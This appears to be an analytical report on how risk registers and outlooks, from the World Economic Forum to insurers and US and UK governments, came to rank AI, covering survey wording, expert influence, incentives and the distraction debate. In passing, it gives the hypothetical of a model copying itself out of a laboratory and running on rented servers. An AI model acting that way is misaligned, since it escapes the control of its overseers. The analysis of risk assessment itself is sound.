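In the American assessment, Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to each threat, from preventing it to recovering afterwards. For a supervolcano, they suggest evacuations and untested ideas such as tents in the stratosphere to contain the erupted material. For AI, they suggest prevention and oversight, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They leave the entry for reducing the severity of an AI disaster blank, and mark response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways are too uncertain. Yet response and recovery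 are the main work of FEMA, which helped to commission the assessment. Willis and colleagues also recommend that governments draw up plans once a risk assessment has "adequate evidence" behind it, which could delay planning for AI until after the first disaster.

There is a strong case against giving AI a single score, which would combine too many different events, but the case for including at least one AI emergency in the register is stronger than the British government's position suggests. Officials could describe a few distinct events, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory and keeps running on rented servers, and explain who would respond, without claiming to know how likely the events are. The government did something similar in 2025, when it kept the register's entry on malicious drones but removed the chart showing the risk's likelihood and impact.

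## What moved AI up the lists

British officials left AI off their grid in July 2026, six months after the World Economic Forum reported that its respondents ranked AI fifth among global risks for the next ten years. The table shows when each series first mentioned AI, first gave it its own entry or section, and first described it in catastrophic terms.

| Series | First mention | Own entry or section | First catastrophic wording |
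|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, *Global Risks Report* | By 2015 | 2024 | 2015 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 |
| US *Global Trends* | By 2008 | 2021 | 2021 |
| US catastrophic risk assessment | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| US annual threat assessment | By 2016 | By 2016 | None |
| UK National Risk Register | By 2023 | 2023, as a chronic risk | None |
| Eurasia Group, *Top Risks* | By 2018 | 2023 | None |
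| Allianz Risk Barometer | By 2017 | 2026 | None |
| AXA *Future Risks Report* | By 2023 | None, shared with big data | None |
| Swiss Re SONAR | By 2017 | 2017, on AI legislation | None |
| Actuaries' survey of emerging risks | By 2026 | By 2026 | None |
| UN *Global Risk Report* | 2025 | None, shared with frontier technologies | None |
| IMF outlooks | By 2024 | 2025, on the AI boom | None |

"By" means that an earlier edition may have been the first. The last column uses the strict test, so Eurasia Group's 2025 warning of an AI "breakout" doesn't count.

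Four of the thirteen series have described AI as a possible catastrophe. Three of them first did so in the same edition that first gave AI its own entry, and the Forum's reports did so nine years before giving AI its own entry.

### Events and the editions that followed

| Event | Date | An early outlook that could reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | World Economic Forum, January 2015: cites the book |
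| Open letter on AI research priorities | January 2015 | World Economic Forum, January 2016: widens its technology entry to include unintended harm |
| AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | March 2016 | World Economic Forum, January 2017: a chapter on AI |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | Eurasia Group, January 2023: AI ranked third |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | UK register, August 2023: AI listed as a chronic risk |
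| Extinction statement | May 2023 | World Economic Forum, January 2024: AI sixth over ten years |
| Bletchley summit on AI safety | November 2023 | Eurasia Group, January 2024: "Ungoverned AI" |
| Public alarm about AI | From September 2026 | The outlooks of January 2027 |

The Future of Life Institute organised both letters. The 2015 letter called for research into making AI safe and beneficial, and the 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

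The 2015 letter can't have prompted the Forum's page on AI, because both came out in the same month and the Forum had interviewed Stuart Russell the previous November. The Bletchley summit can't have raised AI to sixth place in the Forum's 2024 report either, because the survey closed three weeks before the summit began.

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). The January outlooks will be the first that can reflect this. The World Economic Forum closed its previous survey on 22 September. If it kept to that timetable in 2026, many respondents answered before much of the surge. Allianz polls later in the year, and Eurasia Group can revise its list until shortly before publication. If AI rises in those two lists but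 not in the Forum's, the difference in timing may be the reason.

### Two surveys, before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release offers the best chance to test whether an event changed people's minds, because the World Economic Forum ran one survey just before it and another nine months after. According to the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), respondents to the earlier survey answered between 7 September and 5 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after that survey closed. The Forum published the results on 11 January 2023, when newspapers were full of stories about the chatbot, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for evidence that experts had seen ChatGPT and were unconcerned.

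The next survey ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023. By then, respondents had had time to try ChatGPT and to hear about the pause letter and the extinction statement. On 13 September, while the survey was open, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament.

| | Autumn 2022 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,249 | 1,490 |
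| Risks on the list | 32 | 34 |
| Entry containing AI, two years | 32nd | 29th |
| Entry containing AI, ten years | 18th | 6th |
| Frontier technologies without AI, two years | – | 34th |
| Frontier technologies without AI, ten years | – | 24th |
| Misinformation and disinformation, two years | 16th | 1st |
| Misinformation and disinformation, ten years | 11th | 5th |

The climb from 18th to sixth may partly reflect a change in the World Economic Forum's survey. In 2022 the Forum asked respondents to give a single score to AI, brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse together, while in 2023 it asked about AI alone.

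How much this matters depends on how people score an entry that combines several technologies. Suppose a respondent thinks AI deserves a 6 for severity, biotechnology and geoengineering a 5 each, brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing a 3 each, and the metaverse a 2. If she averages them, she gives the combined entry a 4. A year later, when AI is listed alone, she gives it a 6 without having changed her mind. But if she scores an entry by the worst thing in it, she gives a 6 both times. If all respondents shared her views and scored this second way, the score would rise only if they became more worried about AI.

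Logically, respondents should score a category by its worst item. Any harm from AI was also a harm from frontier technologies, so the broader category can't be less severe than AI alone. If respondents had reasoned this way, most of AI's climb would be real. But people often don't, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that people give a danger more weight when a questionnaire names it separately.

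Once AI was no longer in the category, the remaining frontier technologies fell to 24th in the ten-year ranking. The ranks don't show whether AI had been raising the category's score even before ChatGPT or respondents had become less concerned about quantum computing.

The World Economic Forum also changed much of the rest of the list. It removed three failures of governance, two on climate and one on international cooperation, that had all ranked above frontier technologies in the ten-year ranking. Their removal alone would have moved frontier technologies from 18th to 15th. The Forum also added seven risks, including critical change to Earth systems, which entered in second place.

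The Forum could have separated the effect of the new wording from the change in respondents' opinions by giving half of them the old entry and half the new one. The difference between the two halves' scores would have measured the effect of the wording, and the change in the old entry's score since 2022 would have measured the change in opinion. The Forum gave everyone the new list, so nobody can make that comparison.

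Misinformation is a somewhat better test because its name didn't change. It climbed 15 places in the two-year outlook and six in the ten-year outlook, and splitting an entry can't explain that rise. The test is still imperfect because the Forum moved misinformation from its societal category to its technological one. The phrase "AI-generated" on the 2023 list of current crises may also have influenced respondents, since the 2022 list had no option on AI or false information.

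Part of the pattern is older than ChatGPT. In the World Economic Forum's 2022 ranking, respondents already saw frontier technologies as a longer-term danger, placing them last over the next two years but 14 places higher over the next ten.

### New capabilities

Other series give better evidence that more capable AI changed people's minds. Bremmer and Kupchan ranked AI third five weeks after ChatGPT came out, and they didn't use a questionnaire, so a change in wording can't explain the ranking. AXA kept AI and big data as a single entry from 2023 to 2026, and that entry rose to first place. The UN ran two surveys that each covered 28 risks, and respondents were more worried about AI in the second.

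Allianz's rankings fit less well. Its "new technologies" entry rose only from 14th to 12th in the year after ChatGPT's release, and its big jump came two years later, when Allianz renamed the entry. The Forum's scores fit worst, since AI's average ten-year severity score hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

AI's capabilities also can't explain the catastrophic wording of 2015. That year, the Forum's examples of what AI could do were winning a quiz show and driving a car.

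News coverage of a new capability may also change a ranking, without any careful judgement of danger. Muir-Wood (2019), in *Global Risks for 2019?*, complained that the Forum's lists of the top five risks were "reactive" and reflected recent events. He was writing for RMS, a company that models natural disasters for insurers. By his reasoning, AI's rise after 2022 partly reflects how much people had been reading about it.

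*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases*, a preprint, compares the likelihoods in the Forum's reports from 2006 to 2024 with the shocks that happened and finds a poor match in most categories of risk. This finding is compatible with the earlier criticism, because people who rate a danger highly just after it strikes will usually be late. Neither criticism shows that the Forum's respondents are wrong about AI, since there has been no AI catastrophe to compare with their ratings, but their record makes a high rank weak evidence of a high risk.

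### Researchers near the draft

In September 2012 two Stockholm social scientists, Garsten and Sörbom, visited the Forum's headquarters to ask how it made the report. They write in *Risk, resilience, and alternative futures* that the team had only seven members and relied on a large network of outsiders. A danger could make the list only if it affected more than one region and more than one industry, and no single party could solve it. The team had just lengthened the list from 37 risks to 50 so that the entries would be of similar breadth. By 2015 it had cut the list to 28.

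"All the experts that we talk to have one agenda or another," the managing director said in an interview, so the team consulted several groups to stop any one of them from pushing an idea through. She also didn't want to repackage old news, but thought that if the report went too far out, "it becomes science fiction".

This helps to explain how the extinction argument got into the Forum's report. A team of seven can't check every claim about synthetic biology or machine goals, so it depends heavily on the experts it consults. Stuart Russell had written a leading textbook, which made him a safe choice to consult on an idea that sounded like science fiction. The page he helped to write states explicitly that the danger is nothing like Hollywood's version, a reassurance the Forum presumably needed.

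Oxford's involvement in the report wasn't enough by itself to make AI prominent in it. The Oxford Martin School's *WEF calls for long term thinking and global co-operation* (2014) records that the school's director, its head of policy and several programme directors had joined workshops and discussions for the 2014 edition, but no entry in that year's survey named AI. The Forum's 2015 edition had Russell as a co-author and included a page on AI.

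The 2024 edition fits the same pattern. The World Economic Forum thanked Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute for taking part in its consultations. The chapter on international cooperation cites Bostrom's paper on preventing existential risk, and in the preface the Forum asks whether an arms race in experimental technologies could "present existential threats to humanity". The Forum also warned in this edition of AI in nuclear command.

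All four series that used catastrophic wording had someone from this field close to the drafting. Stuart Armstrong wrote about AI for the Global Challenges Foundation. Jason Matheny reviewed early drafts of *Global Trends 2040* and later headed RAND when it produced the American catastrophic risk assessment. Coverage can narrow when such people leave, as it did at the foundation, where the AI topic was reduced to military decisions once the three institutes no longer supplied contributors.

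Four cases are not many, and the influence could run the other way, since an editor who already wants a passage on extinction will call someone who studies it. Contact with people who study extinction also doesn't guarantee agreement. Munich Re hosted a workshop on the twelve risks in 2014, but insurers did not take up the idea, and RAND's researchers found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years.

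Researchers' influence on the wording also doesn't explain the rankings, which come from well over a thousand votes. In the Forum's 2023 survey, academics ranked AI lower than business people did. Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) found that scientists rated global risks higher than people in business and economics did. These findings are compatible, because scientists can rate risks higher in general and still rank AI lower relative to other risks.

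### New names for entries

AI made its largest jumps in the Forum's and Allianz's lists in the year each began listing it separately. AXA's and Eurasia Group's lists show that a new name can't fully explain AI's rise. Still, a graph of AI's rank over time should probably have a gap in the line at 2024 for the Forum and at 2026 for Allianz.

The World Economic Forum attributed its seven new risks to "observed trends" but did not explain why it separated AI from the other technologies. An organization is unlikely to create a separate entry for a subject it considers minor, so the new entry is evidence that someone changed their mind about AI between the two surveys. That may have been a core team of three people rather than the 1,490 respondents.

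Names for risks also spread from one list to another. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report*, for example, drew partly on other institutions' lists. The Forum asks about "adverse outcomes" of AI, the UN about "negative outcomes", and North American actuaries about "adverse outcomes". The three lists did not come to include nearly the same entry independently, but respondents were free to rate it as they liked, so their concern may well be independent.

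### What publishers have to gain

Insurers benefit when companies worry about AI, and consultancies benefit when investors do. But most of these interests have hardly changed since 2008, and an insurer that wanted to frighten its customers could already have picked AI in 2016, so these interests can't easily explain why AI rose up the lists.

The Forum's reports allow a rough test of the commercial explanation. The insurer Zurich and the broker Marsh McLennan, which both had a commercial interest, were partners in the 2024 edition. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) says that the Forum alone produced it. If the partners had been inflating AI's importance, its rank should have fallen after they left, but it stayed sixth in the ten-year ranking and then rose to fifth. The test is rough because the partners never controlled the votes, but the result doesn't support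 the commercial explanation.

Allianz's behaviour is mixed, since it used its ranking to advertise but also admitted how few losses it could confirm.

A publisher's interests explain more about which harms it chooses to discuss. Garsten and Sörbom point out that about 1,000 member companies fund the Forum, which gives business a strong voice in its discussions. The preprint on the Forum's reports found that their text gives more weight to economics than the survey answers do, and less to environmental and social matters. It also found that the reports increasingly treat global risks as problems for experts and regulators. The Forum's 2026 chapter on AI is mostly about jobs, as one would expect from such an organisation. Its 2015 warning about extinction and its 2024 warning about nuclear war are harder to explain this way, since neither is an obvious commercial concern for its members.

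The same goes for official bodies. The IMF's economists write about share prices and intelligence agencies write about China because those are their jobs. They had the same jobs when they hardly mentioned AI, so their jobs don't explain why they mention it more now.

### Political direction

Politics has mostly led to cuts in the American reports. The 2025 annual threat assessment had no heading for technology, the 2026 edition dropped disinformation made by AI, and Tulsi Gabbard closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*. Critics have a plausible political explanation for dropping disinformation and closing the group, although neither decision was openly about AI.

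The 2026 threat assessment does not easily fit a simple version of this explanation, because it gave AI its own heading under the same president and director. A government can give AI more prominence as an area of competition with China while no longer listing it as a source of false news. Political direction therefore seems to affect how AI is framed at least as much as the amount of attention it gets.

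Politicians also helped to raise AI's profile in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risk in public, notes that the question of extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. The British government listed AI as a chronic risk in its risk register that August, while it was preparing to host the summit. The timing suggests a link, but the government could have listed AI for the same reasons as everyone else.

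There is little sign that governments directed the private outlooks. Allianz, AXA and Eurasia Group do not report to any government, and AI rose on the two insurers' lists in 2026 regardless of the US administration's views. Politics influenced the American assessment of catastrophic risk differently, through a law that required officials to publish something they otherwise might not have. That law was enacted only about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have prompted it.

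### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think that catastrophic language does harm wherever it comes from. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already "poses risks today". The editorial called such talk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. A week later, *The Washington Post* reported on the popularity of AI doomsday as a subject at elite universities and described the danger as purely hypothetical. One critic it quoted thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

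This argument has some merit. Ministers have limited attention, and time spent on runaway machines leaves less for problems such as a biased benefits system. Talk of a distant superintelligence can also suit companies that would rather not discuss what their current products do.

*Big bang, low bar* replies with an ordinary principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People insure their houses without expecting a fire. The principle justifies investigating the danger, but it doesn't determine how much of a report or a budget the danger should get.

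In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether the distraction happens. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about the existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not distract them from the immediate harms.

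That is good evidence about newspaper readers but weaker evidence about governments and research funders, whose time and money really are limited. A headline in an experiment can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying. Polls also suggest that people can hold both worries at once. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cites surveys in which Americans expressed concern about both job losses and existential threats.

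The outlooks show little sign that concern about catastrophe has drawn attention away from near-term harms. The Forum gave near-term harms far more space than catastrophe in both 2015 and 2026. Across these publications, extinction has received less attention than job losses.

The choice between present and future harms may also be less stark than the editorial assumed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025 and had them rate 24 risks on the same scale. If business continues as usual, the experts thought, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with practical safeguards, they gave five risks a chance that high:

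- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the centralisation of power

The study counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than Bostrom and Cirkovic used. A wave of unemployment could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so we can learn little about extinction from these answers. But they show that AI experts can rate job losses as a potential catastrophe. Anyone who classifies job losses as "economic" and all frightening risks as "catastrophic" will miss this.
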